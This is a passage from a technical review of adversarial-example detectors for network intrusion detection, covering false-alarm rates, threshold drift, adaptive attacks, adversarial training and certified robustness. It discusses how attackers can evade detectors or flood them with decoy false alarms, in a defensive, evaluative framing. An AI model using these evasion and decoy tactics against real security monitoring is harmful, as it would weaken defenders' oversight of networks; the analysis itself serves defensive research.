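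*Dos and Don'ts* warns that tuning a threshold on test data makes a system look better than it will be in use, because real traffic varies too much for the same trade-off to hold. The best thresholds that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani found for Iceman ranged from 0.024 to 0.4997 across four datasets. An operator therefore cannot copy a threshold from their paper and needs local data to set one.

### Joining two detectors

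An operator with two detectors can raise an alarm when either one flags a flow ("or") or only when both do ("and"). If each has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the choice of rule makes a large difference in the example network.

| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
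| Either detector | 99% | 1.99% | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Both detectors | 81% | 0.01% | 100 | 45% |

Detectors' errors are rarely independent in practice, so requiring both to raise an alarm removes fewer false alarms than independence would predict. A new backup program, for example, may trigger both. If a fifth of one detector's false alarms were also false alarms for the other, the "and" rule would produce 2,000 false alarms a day, and precision would fall to 4%. The rule also misses any evasion that either detector misses. Two detectors that examine different features are more likely to make independent errors, but an attack that changes only timing may then trigger only one of them.

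The intrusion model's own false alarms also count toward the total, because traffic passes only if neither the model nor the evasion detector flags it. This "or" rule applies whether the two run in sequence or in parallel. On traffic like its training data, Bunzel and Siwakoti's autoencoder would flag about 50,000 benign windows in a million, and RLD's 51 false alarms would add very little to that.

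### Drift and recalibration

Ordinary traffic changes over time, and this drift increases false alarms by the largest factor at strict thresholds. If the scores of clean flows are normally distributed and all rise by one standard deviation, a threshold set at the 95th percentile goes from flagging 5% of clean flows to 26%, about five times as many. A threshold set at the 99.99th percentile goes from flagging 100 clean flows per million to about 3,300, or 33 times as many.

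Moving to another network can change the rates even more. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* trained two intrusion models on one public dataset and tested them on another. The false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 27% for boosted trees and from 0.8% to 78% for a language model adapted to read flow records. When the datasets were swapped, both models missed at least 96% of attacks. These results are for intrusion models, but an evasion detector that measures distance from known traffic could fail in either way, and an operator might take a lack of alerts to mean that there were no attacks.

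*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examined detectors that look for intrusions in records of how programs and files interact on a computer, and found that a threshold set on benign validation data does not necessarily produce a stable number of false alarms. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) likewise finds no justification for applying false-positive rates from benchmarks to real deployments.

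The obvious remedy is to recompute the threshold regularly from recent traffic, but that traffic may contain unnoticed evasions, which can raise the threshold too far. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the 100th highest score among a million recent flows, and the 1,000 highest-scoring flows are all adversarial. The detector will then flag only about a tenth of similar evasions in future. If the operator sets the threshold to allow fewer alarms, it takes fewer unnoticed evasions to cause this problem.

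Drift detectors can indicate when to recalibrate or retrain. Transcend, which Jordaney and co-authors published in 2017 for malware classifiers, measures how poorly a new input fits the class that the model has predicted. It then computes the share of that class's known examples that fit no better:

$$p(x) = \frac{\text{number of known examples with } \alpha_i \ge \alpha_x}{\text{number of known examples}}$$

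Here $\alpha$ measures how different an example is from the rest of its class. A value of 0.01 means that only 1% of the known examples fit as badly as the new input, so the model's prediction is unreliable. CADE, a later method by Yang and co-authors, trains an autoencoder to place examples of the same class close together and reports inputs that lie far from every class. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest using Transcend to decide when to retrain Maverick but did not test the combination.

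Neither method can reliably tell whether an unusual flow results from drift or evasion. Both measure how far an input lies from known examples, as a density-based evasion detector does. A disguised flood and a new video-call program can both lie far from known traffic, but an evasion that closely resembles benign traffic may not look like drift.

Patterns across many flows are more informative. A software update tends to change the scores of many computers within a few days and for no apparent gain, whereas an intruder may control only one or two machines. An operator could also send test traffic, such as a scheduled file transfer, and watch its scores. If they rise along with everyone else's, the network has probably changed. If they stay the same while one computer's scores rise, that computer is worth investigating. This evidence is not conclusive either, because an attack can coincide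 with an update.

### Block, hold, rank or log

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what each one costs. If blocking a clean flow costs $C$ and letting an adversarial flow through costs $L$, blocking pays when precision exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a successful evasion does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked flow, blocking reduces the expected harm when precision is above about 1%. The detector with 50,000 false alarms is below that level, and RLD, at 66%, is well above it. On a vehicle bus, where a blocked message might control the brakes, $C$ could be as large as $L$ or larger, and even 66% might not be enough.

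Holding a flow until someone has checked it is less disruptive than blocking it, but it takes staff time. Logging requires little more than storage, so an operator could log every flow that scores above the 95th percentile for later investigation, send the highest-scoring flows to an analyst in order of score, and block only the most extreme.

Axelsson thought that operators would stop trusting a system if half of its alarms were false. No experiments on intrusion detection existed at the time, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations and factories. Trained reviewers may be able to work with such a rate. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector that monitors AI agents inside a company and passes suspicious sessions to human analysts. They judged 34% of the alerts to be real, 17% to be correct but harmless (mostly the company's own security tests), and 49% to be false. However,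 sorting alerts was these analysts' job, whereas the security officer in Axelsson's example had other duties.

An operator can also raise the base rate by checking only the traffic where evasion would do the most harm, as *Evaluating Deception* suggests for high-value transactions. If 20,000 of the million flows go to sensitive servers and include 80 of the 100 adversarial ones, the detector with a 5% false-positive rate raises about 1,000 false alarms instead of 50,000. Precision rises from 0.2% to 7%, but the other 20 evasions go unchecked.

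Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare and that ignoring all signals makes the system useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. A simple rule of this kind would act only when the detector flags three flows from one source in the same clock hour. If 1,000 computers each send 1,000 flows a day at an even pace and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags 1,000 flows a day. If the errors are independent, the rule would reduce these to about one false alarm every three or four days. In practice, one computer with unusual software could trigger the rule every hour, and an attacker who sends only two altered flows an hour would never trigger it.

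### Iceman's four labels

Iceman uses the evasion check to sort alerts as well as raise them. It combines the intrusion model's label with the result of the check, which tests whether someone has altered the flow.

| Intrusion model's label | Iceman's verdict | Resulting label | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Unaltered | Likely true alarm | Red |
| Attack | Altered | Likely false alarm | Orange |
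| Benign | Altered | Likely missed attack | Red |
| Benign | Unaltered | Likely benign | Green, no alert |

In this design, wrongly flagging an unaltered attack is no longer harmless, because Iceman treats it as benign traffic altered to look like an attack and moves it from red to orange. A wrongly flagged benign flow goes straight to red, so an analyst would look at these false alarms first.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested the labels on the same four datasets as before. The table shows how many false alarms the intrusion model raised and how many remained after relabelling.

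| Dataset | Correct labels | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | 100% | 7,552 | 0 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 98% | 11,520 | 0 |
| HCRL-Survival-Analysis | 99% | 10,800 | 0 |
| CIC-IoV-2024 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Some false alarms remained despite the zeros in the last column. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani calculated those zeros from the share of the original false alarms that Iceman recognised, which leaves out any new ones it created. Iceman's overall false-positive rate was 4% on CIC-IoT-2023 and 2% on HCRL-Survival-Analysis. Each test had more than 10,000 benign samples, so a few hundred must still have been labelled as attacks.

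On three of the datasets, the intrusion model's false-positive rate on unaltered data was 0.00, so its ordinary mistakes can explain few of the false alarms in the "before" column. Nearly all of them must have come from benign samples that the researchers had altered to look like attacks. On APA-DDoS, all of the altered samples seem to have been of this kind, so that test contained practically no disguised attacks. On CIC-IoV-2024, nearly all of the altered samples seem to have been disguised attacks. The near-perfect figures therefore show that Iceman can remove false alarms caused deliberately, but they are little evidence that it would reduce the everyday ones that tire analysts.

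### False alarms on purpose

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani count deliberate false alarms as an attack in both of their papers, because enough false alarms can make the detection system useless without disabling it. Axelsson cites a version of the idea from 1948, an observation that burglars do best to tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

Attackers may be able to trigger an evasion detector deliberately with harmless but unusual traffic, without having to fool the intrusion model. If an intruder triggered 1,000 false alarms this way in the example network, RLD's precision would fall from 66% to about 9%, even though it would still catch the same evasions. An operator who then raised the threshold would miss some of those evasions.

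Grouping alerts by source limits the damage, because 1,000 decoys from one computer become a single item on the analyst's list, which also shows which computer the intruder controls. Decoys from many computers are harder to contain. If the system blocks sources automatically, an attacker may not need to distract an analyst, because decoys that appear to come from an innocent machine will get that machine cut off. Temporary limits on a source's traffic are safer than permanent blocks here, because their effects end soon after the decoys stop.

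## Attackers who know about the evasion detector

An evasion detector is also a model, so attackers can try to fool it too. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a malicious flow that still works but that the intrusion model labels benign and the evasion detector does not flag.

Suppose an attacker could alter a flood in 10,000 ways without stopping it from working. The intrusion model labels 400 of the altered versions benign, and the evasion detector flags 392 of those. An attacker who does not know about the detector picks one of the 400 roughly at random and has a 2% chance of getting through, so a test against such attackers gives a true-positive rate of 98%. An attacker who knows both models can search for the eight that the detector misses, and needs to find only one. The true-positive rate does not reflect this because it is an average over the flows that a particular attack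 produces.

### Published defences that failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on image recognition. They considered three attackers. The first is unaware of the detector. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows its design and training method but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

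Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than expected even against an attacker unaware of them. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

Carlini and Wagner measured the remaining protection by how much the attacker had to change an image. The table gives the average distance between original and altered images of handwritten digits for four of the detectors.

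| Detector | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 |
| Separate neural network | 2.31 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 |
| Density estimate | 3.81 |

The extra class and the separate network each flagged about 98% of the altered digits when the attacker didn't know about them. Once the attacker took them into account, every attack succeeded, with changes only 10% to 13% larger than on an unprotected model. The density estimate was harder to evade on digits, where the changes needed began to be visible, but it was useless on colour photographs.

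Several network detectors use the same designs. Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod, Debicha, and Alatawi all train models with an extra class for adversarial flows, and the detector that Wang and colleagues compared with MANDA combines the density and dropout measures. The image versions also had high detection rates until someone attacked them directly, though this does not prove that the network versions would fail in the same way.

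Dropout uncertainty was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images in their first adaptive attack. They then changed what the attack optimised, and it succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have looked fairly strong, so a failed adaptive attack may be the result of a weak attack rather than a good detector.

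Researchers later began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers had attempted adaptive tests themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each one has to fit the defence. A developer who runs only a standard package of attacks has therefore not yet tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

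### From a detector to a classifier

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt very high detection rates. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone who can reliably detect changes of a given size can also build a classifier that gives the right label despite changes half that size. Researchers have struggled for years to build such classifiers. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, the results are probably overstated.

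The proof treats the classifier and its detector, here the intrusion model and the evasion detector, as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. This system is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a clean flow $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered flow $\hat{x}$ with $d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$, either returns $y$ or rejects $\hat{x}$. Here $d$ measures the size of the change.

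The new classifier has no option to reject. It handles a flow $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. It runs the system on $\hat{x}$. If the system returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that input.
3. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

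Suppose the system is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker changes $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the system accepts the altered flow, its label is correct. If it rejects the flow, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ and the system accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ the search finds also has the right label, because it cannot be far from $x$:

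$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Suppose a flood lasts 20 seconds and a system is robust to changes of up to 10 seconds, so it labels every version between 10 and 30 seconds "malicious" or rejects it. If an attacker stretches the flood to 24 seconds and the system rejects it, the classifier searches 5 seconds either side, from 19 to 29 seconds. It will find at least the original at 20 seconds, and nothing that the system labels "benign". If the attacker stretches the flood to 28 seconds, the search runs from 23 to 33 seconds and might find a version labeled "benign" at 32 seconds. The guarantee therefore only covers changes of up to 5 seconds, half the distance the system is robust to.

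Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse. If a classifier is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, it can be made robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$. However, the resulting system also rejects clean inputs close to the decision boundary.

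To check published claims, Tramèr took 14 detectors for images and worked out what classifier each one's claimed results implied. For 12 of them, that classifier would have been far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a perturbation size where the best classifier reached 30%. For Feinman and colleagues' detector, the implied accuracy was at least 43%, compared with 36% for the best classifier. Tramèr says the main reason for such results is that most of the developers tested fixed attacks and then assumed their detector would stop all attacks.

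The proof covers only claims about every possible change within a given distance. It does not show that detection is impossible or that any particular detector fails, and a detector that stops unskilled attackers does not contradict it. Detection can still be useful, because detecting changes twice as large as a classifier can withstand is a real advantage.

The new classifier would usually be too slow to run. With 78 features and only ten values to try for each, an exhaustive search would cover $10^{78}$ inputs. Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because more computing power has not so far made classifiers more robust. More training data has, but the construction needs no extra data. This argument is based on experience, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

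### How far the proof applies to traffic

Tramèr does not discuss network traffic, where protocol rules exclude many altered flows. The proof still holds if the rules only exclude impossible flows, because the classifier can restrict its search to possible flows, which always include the original.

The proof fails if the attacker can change traffic in only one direction. Suppose the attacker can lengthen the 20-second flood by up to 10 seconds but cannot shorten it. A robust system only has to handle versions between 20 and 30 seconds, and it may correctly accept an ordinary 18-second download as benign. If the attacker sends a 22-second version and the system rejects it, the classifier searches from 17 to 27 seconds and may find the download and wrongly return "benign". Searching only upwards from 22 seconds would not help, because the original flood is shorter than that and the system may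 reject everything longer.

The requirement that the attack still work can have the same effect. A harmless flow may lie close to an attack in feature space even though no attacker could turn one into the other without breaking the attack. So detection might be easier for realistic traffic than the proof suggests. Nobody has shown that it is, and a feature-space test that allows changes in both directions cannot show it.

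Wang and colleagues did allow changes in both directions, so the proof applies to their results for MANDA. On NSL-KDD, at a false-positive rate of 5%, MANDA missed 4.07% of the Carlini-Wagner flows, and the intrusion model mislabelled 9.36% of the clean records. Adding up the three kinds of error, as Tramèr does, leaves

$$100 - 5 - 4.07 - 9.36 = 81.57\%$$

If no other attack within the 5% limit on each feature did better than this one, MANDA's results would imply that a classifier exists that is at least 81.57% accurate when an attacker changes features by up to 2.5% of their range. At that limit, Wang and colleagues' unprotected network was 52.61% accurate. This large gap does not prove that the detection rate is wrong, because an intrusion model trained to resist such changes might be much more accurate. Comparing MANDA with such a model on the same data would show how surprising its results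 are.

### MANDA against a more confident attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about MANDA, which checks for flows near the decision boundary and for flows whose label disagrees with similar known traffic. The attacker tried to escape the boundary test by moving flows further past the boundary, which made the intrusion model more confident in the wrong label. The margin in the table is the model's probability for the wrong class minus its probability for the right one. The other columns give AUC on NSL-KDD.

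| Margin | Boundary test | Manifold test | MANDA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.952 |
| 0.2 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| 0.4 | 0.903 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| 0.8 | 0.895 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

As the margin grew, the boundary test's AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.895, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, but the full system's AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.980. They concluded that MANDA is effective against this type of attack.

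The full system improved because the attacker's strategy made the attack easier for the manifold test to detect. The altered attack in the earlier worked example had a margin of 0.8 and a manifold score of about 0.40. With the same neighbours but a margin of 0.1, the score would have been only about 0.12. The larger margin helped the attacker evade the other test but raised the manifold score. Someone who knew how MANDA worked would not choose this strategy, or would at least keep the margin small.

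Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who also tried to make the flow resemble benign traffic, as a full adaptive test would have. They left this out because they assume that an altered attack must stay close to its original class, but flow statistics do not guarantee this. Such an attacker might succeed, because Carlini and Wagner defeated a density estimate that also compares inputs with known data, and MANDA itself did worse in *NetDiffuser*'s tests of flows that stay close to real traffic. The adaptive test shows that greater confidence alone does not defeat MANDA, but it does not show whether an attacker who targeted both scores would succeed.

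### What makes adaptive attacks harder on a network

Most of the failures above involve images, where an attacker can change any pixel, test the result privately and try again without penalty. Evasion is harder for an intruder on a network, so a detector may still be worth having even with no guarantee of catching every attack.

An attacker can change only some features of network traffic. Wang and colleagues altered 200 denial-of-service records but allowed changes to only six of the 41 fields. Only 51 of the records evaded the intrusion model, and an evasion detector would have reduced that number further. Bunzel and Siwakoti found that altered timing may be lost in conversion to packets, so the real limits are stricter.

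Larger changes can also weaken an intruder's attack, even though they may do little harm to an attack on images. When Carlini and Wagner defeated dropout uncertainty on colour photographs, the images changed five times as much as before but still looked the same to a person. If an evasion detector forces an intruder to double the gaps between packets, however, a flood delivers half as many packets per second, so the detector weakens the attack without flagging it. Detection rates do not measure this benefit, so researchers could also report how much the attack is weakened.

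Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection. Carlini and Wagner gave one attacker only the 5% of the training data that the defender had not used, and the attack on the density estimate worked just as well as before. Attacks on dropout uncertainty also worked on a separately trained model 90% of the time, or 98% when the changes to the input were 15% larger. But in these experiments the attacker's data came from the same collection as the defender's. An intruder would need traffic that resembles the target's training traffic, and one organisation's traffic can differ greatly from another's. Hiding the training traffic may therefore help more than hiding the detector's design, which an attacker can often learn by buying the product.

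The intruder also gets little feedback. Even if the system blocks traffic automatically, the intruder cannot tell from a failed connection which of the two models caused the block. Suppose 5% of an intruder's altered flows pass both models and the outcomes are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$, but on average 19 of the 20 attempts fail, and each failure triggers an alert or a block. Query monitoring could link these failures even if nobody investigated them individually.

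These obstacles make an attack harder, but they depend on circumstances that can change. An intruder who has already copied a month of the organisation's traffic and owns the same product faces few of them. Few studies directly measure the detection rate against intruders who know that a detector exists but cannot query it, and the rate against unaware attackers is a poor estimate of it.

### What a sound test requires

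A sound test includes an attacker who knows both the intrusion model and the evasion detector, and researchers have to show that this attacker is competent. The attack should succeed almost every time when there are no limits on how the attacker can change the input, and loosening those limits should never make it less successful. The attack should also greatly reduce the intrusion model's detection rate when no evasion detector is present, because otherwise the detector has little to prevent.

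In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) tested their detector against two attacks that used full knowledge of it. The detector computes a suspicion score from three signs: how uncertain six intrusion-detection models are, how much they disagree, and how far a flow lies from benign training traffic. The attacks tried to lower this score while still getting the flow misclassified. Olukola and Rahimi report a 4.2% success rate for the stronger attack.

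This attack was too weak to reveal much about AMDS, since it did not lower the suspicion score at all. AMDS slightly reduced the six models' accuracy under the attack, from 95.8% to 94.4%. The reported success rate of 4.2% equals the error rate of the models without AMDS (100 − 95.8), so it may not describe AMDS. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that an attacker cannot easily reduce all three signs together and still fool the models. That may be true, but Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout uncertainty also seemed to show that the defence worked. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that results from two attacks are not a guarantee.

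The altered traffic must also be real. Researchers should send it across a test network, record it where the sensor would, compute the features from the recording, and confirm that the attack still works. A flood, for example, should still slow the server. Tests that only alter feature vectors don't meet this requirement. Neither do tests on packets that exist only in a file, because a busy network would change their timing again.

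Training data should come from an earlier period than test data, but Wang and colleagues divided CICIDS2017 at random. Flows from the same flood are often nearly identical, so a random split can put one in the training set and its near-copy in the test set. This matters most for detectors such as MANDA that compare flows with known traffic. Even when researchers alter the test flow slightly, the detector can still match it to the near-copy in the training set and identify its original class. On a live network, the detector would have no such copy of a new attack.

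The test should include attack types and evasion methods that were not in the detector's training data. NSL-KDD provides some unseen attack types, since its test set contains 14 that are missing from its training set. Unseen evasion methods matter just as much, because TAD missed nearly all Carlini-Wagner records on CICIDS2017 after training on FGSM alone.

Finally, researchers should set the threshold on separate clean traffic and report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommended a false-positive rate of 1% as a minimum standard for comparison. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real evasions on most networks, so operators also need results at much lower false-positive rates.

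The AMDS results show that a detector with a high average AUC can still miss most flows from some attacks. Olukola and Rahimi report an average AUC of 0.942 over seven ordinary attacks. They tuned the threshold to flag 10% of clean validation flows. At that threshold, AMDS flagged 2.4% of FGSM flows and between 1.8% and 14.0% of PGD flows, depending on the version of the attack. Flagging 10% of all flows at random would have caught about 10% of each.

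The two sets of figures do not fit together. If a detector catches only 2.4% of adversarial flows at a false-positive rate of 10%, its AUC can be at most

$$0.1 \times 0.024 + 0.9 \times 1 \approx 0.902$$

but the AUC reported for FGSM is 0.943. One possible explanation is that AMDS has a fast first stage, which passes a flow as clean without computing the suspicion score if the six models are confident and agree. This stage handled 76.5% of the samples. If the AUC leaves it out and the detection rates include it, both sets of figures could be correct. An operator would then get the detection rates, not the AUC.

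The table compares three network studies from 2026 with these requirements.

| Requirement | Alatawi | Olukola and Rahimi | Bunzel and Siwakoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows both models | No, works through a substitute model | Yes, but both attacks were weak | No, unaware of the detectors |
| Sent traffic that still works | No, feature vectors | No, feature vectors | No, though one detector was tested on saved packets |
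| Training data earlier than test data | No, split by class | No, split by class | Not stated |
| Unseen evasion methods | No, same eight in training and test | No, the detector learns from the attacks it faces | No, a single method |
| Low, fixed false-positive rate | No, the main index combines other measures | Threshold tuned for 10% | Yes, below 0.1% in the test |

None of the three meets all the requirements. Bunzel and Siwakoti come closest on false alarms, but it is unclear how much harmless traffic their clean windows contained. They leave adaptive attackers to future work and expect that someone could make their detectors less effective by optimising against them. Of the three, only Olukola and Rahimi tested an informed attacker. A useful next experiment would be to test AMDS against a stronger attack that can at least lower the suspicion score, which would need no new data.

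## Detection combined with robustness training

An operator can also train the intrusion model to be harder to fool. This leaves fewer evasions for the evasion detector to find, but the remaining ones may be easier or harder to spot, so the operator has to evaluate the two defences together.

### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training means training the intrusion model on altered examples with their correct labels. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss $L$, which grows as the model's output moves away from the right label. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each example instead:

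$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $y_i$ is the correct label of flow $x_i$, and $\Delta(x_i)$ is the set of changes an attacker may make to that flow.

Suppose a model gives a 20-second flood a 90% probability of being malicious. The usual logarithmic loss is then $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. Suppose also that an attacker can stretch the flood to as much as 30 seconds, and that the loss is highest for the 28-second version, which the model gives a probability of only 20%. That loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. Adversarial training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this highest loss. After the parameters change, a different version may have the highest loss, so the search for it has to be repeated.

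This repeated search slows training. If PGD takes ten steps to find a bad version, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one, so one hour of training becomes about eleven. elShehaby and Matrawy add that the method often lowers accuracy on clean traffic. In the example, some harmless downloads may look just like a flood stretched to 28 seconds, and a model that learns to flag the flood will also flag those downloads.

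The result also depends on the attacks used in training. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the model may remain weak against changes that PGD does not find. If $\Delta$ covers only timing, the training does not prepare the model for padded packets. If $\Delta$ includes changes that no attacker could make, the model loses accuracy without becoming more robust to feasible attacks.

### Robust splits in decision trees

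Trees have no gradient for PGD to use, so GROOT accounts for the worst case as it grows each tree. Ordinary tree training picks the test that best separates the two classes, often the one with the lowest Gini impurity. For a group of flows in which a share $p$ is malicious, the impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 if all flows have the same label and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed. A test's score is the average impurity of its two branches, weighted by the number of flows in each.

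GROOT assumes that an attacker can push any flow near the threshold to the other side. For each possible test, it computes the highest impurity the attacker could cause, and it chooses the test with the lowest worst case. A formula gives the worst case directly, so GROOT does not have to try every combination of moves.

Suppose a decision tree has to separate ten malicious flows from ten benign ones. A test on packet gaps separates them perfectly, but the attacker can push all ten malicious flows across the threshold. A test on the number of bytes the server returns puts one flow of each kind on the wrong side, but the attacker cannot move any flow across that threshold.

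| Test | Ordinary impurity | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Packet gaps | 0 | 0.50 |
| Returned bytes | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An ordinary tree would split on packet gaps, whereas GROOT would split on returned bytes. GROOT's tree then makes two errors on clean flows, but the attacker cannot move a flow across the split. Accepting more errors on clean flows for robustness can go badly wrong. In Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's experiments, GROOT labelled most benign messages from one car as attacks.

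### Removing features that attackers can change

Removing a feature from a model prevents attackers from exploiting it. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) simulate an evasion attack on real packets and measure how far each feature moves from its original value towards the attack's target value. They report that deleting the features that moved most easily reduced the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases. elShehaby and Matrawy have developed a similar score that rates features by how hard they are to change in actual packets.

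The deleted features may also be the ones that reveal an attack. Zhang and colleagues left out three timing features because an attacker's changes might affect them, and their models then missed most infiltration traffic. When they restored one of the three, the total time between packets coming back from the server, the detection rate for infiltration rose to over 97%.

Removing features from the intrusion model can also leave the evasion detector with less to detect. If the model ignores timing, attackers have no reason to alter timing, so a detector that examines only timing, like those of Bunzel and Siwakoti, will find little.

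### Voting and adversarial training in one experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested both an ensemble and adversarial training on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 before adding the query detector described earlier. Their ensemble combines a fully connected neural network, a convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns, and a C-LSTM, which adds a memory for sequences. A flow passes only if all three label it benign, so an attacker has to fool all of them.

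For adversarial training, they altered 250,000 malicious flows with FGSM and two iterative versions of it. They attacked each network separately and added about 3.45 million altered flows that fooled the networks to the training data. This takes less computation than the formula above, which searches for new weaknesses as the model changes, but the only attacks the new models train on are those that worked against the earlier networks.

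They then ran five black-box attacks on 50,000 malicious flows. The attacks could change 22 timing and volume features by up to 20% each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the five attacks.

| Model | Two classes, before training | Two classes, after | Naming the attack type, before training | Naming the attack type, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 33.8 | 22.9 | 25.2 | 15.2 |
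| CNN | 19.8 | 13.8 | 28.2 | 16.5 |
| C-LSTM | 27.2 | 19.9 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| Vote of all three | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 |

The paper's charts show that adversarial training lowered average success by 5.78 percentage points for two-class models and 6.70 for the others, leaving the 17% and 13% given earlier. The paper's text says that success fell "to" 5.78% and 6.70%, which makes the results look much better.

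Adversarial training helped each individual network but did not improve the two-class vote, which already outperformed all the trained networks. Of the altered flows that fooled the vote before training, 82% still fooled it afterward, compared with 40% to 53% for the individual networks. More training of the same kind does not seem to stop the flows that get past three different networks. Many of these flows are infiltration traffic, which made up a tenth of the attempts and got past the vote more than half the time, accounting for nearly 6 of the 11 percentage points in the vote's overall evasion rate.

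The benefit of adversarial training depends on the attack. The NES attack succeeded against the two-class C-LSTM in 6.3% of attempts before adversarial training and 18.8% after it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this increase and do not consider adversarial training a complete solution.

On clean traffic, the accuracy of the vote fell only from 98.7% to 98.3%, but its precision fell from 96.4% to 94.3%. If the test data had the same mix of benign and attack flows as the whole dataset, the false-positive rate on benign flows rose from about 0.69% to 1.13%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that would add about 4,300 false alarms a day.

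Training also improved detection of unaltered password-guessing attacks on websites. When the models had to name the attack type, the share of these attacks that the vote labelled benign fell from 45% to 7%. The dataset has only 611 flows from these attacks, and the altered copies added thousands more, so the extra examples may have helped as much as the alterations did.

### Certified robustness

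Tests with particular attacks cannot rule out a better one. Certification does, by proving that no permitted change to a given flow will alter its label. For neural networks, a common method is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of a flow, runs the model on each, and takes the most frequent label. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the label "malicious" with probability at least $p$, then no change shorter than

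$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can turn the smoothed model's label to "benign". $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$.

Adding the same amount of noise to every feature suits images, where all pixels have the same range, but not network flows. A change that hardly matters to a flow's duration may change the meaning of a flag. BARS, a method published in 2023 for neural networks that analyse traffic, therefore learns a different amount of noise for each feature and fits the noise to the model's decision boundary, so it can certify robustness to larger changes than uniform noise would allow.

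More noise enlarges the radius $R$ only as long as the label stays stable, and it also blurs the difference between benign and malicious flows. Estimating $p$ reliably takes hundreds or thousands of model runs per flow, which would be hard to fit into a live system. An operator could instead compare two models before deployment by certifying a sample of known attacks. The proof covers only those flows, and only changes within $R$ in feature space. Doubling the duration of a connection may move a flow far outside that radius.

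For tree ensembles, a solver can check a whole range of changes exactly. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) did this for a random forest and for XGBoost boosted trees on a corrected version of CICIDS2017. The solver could change the 42 of 82 features that depend largely on what the attacker sends. For changes that at most roughly double a typical feature, the solver proved that the random forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the sampled attack flows. For XGBoost, this lower bound rounded to 100%.

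Neither tree ensemble had adversarial training. Zaro suggests, but has not checked, that many of the trees' tests use features the attacker cannot change, such as the server's replies. If so, the trees have some of the protection that Han and colleagues get by removing features, while keeping all the features.

### Altered attacks and new attacks

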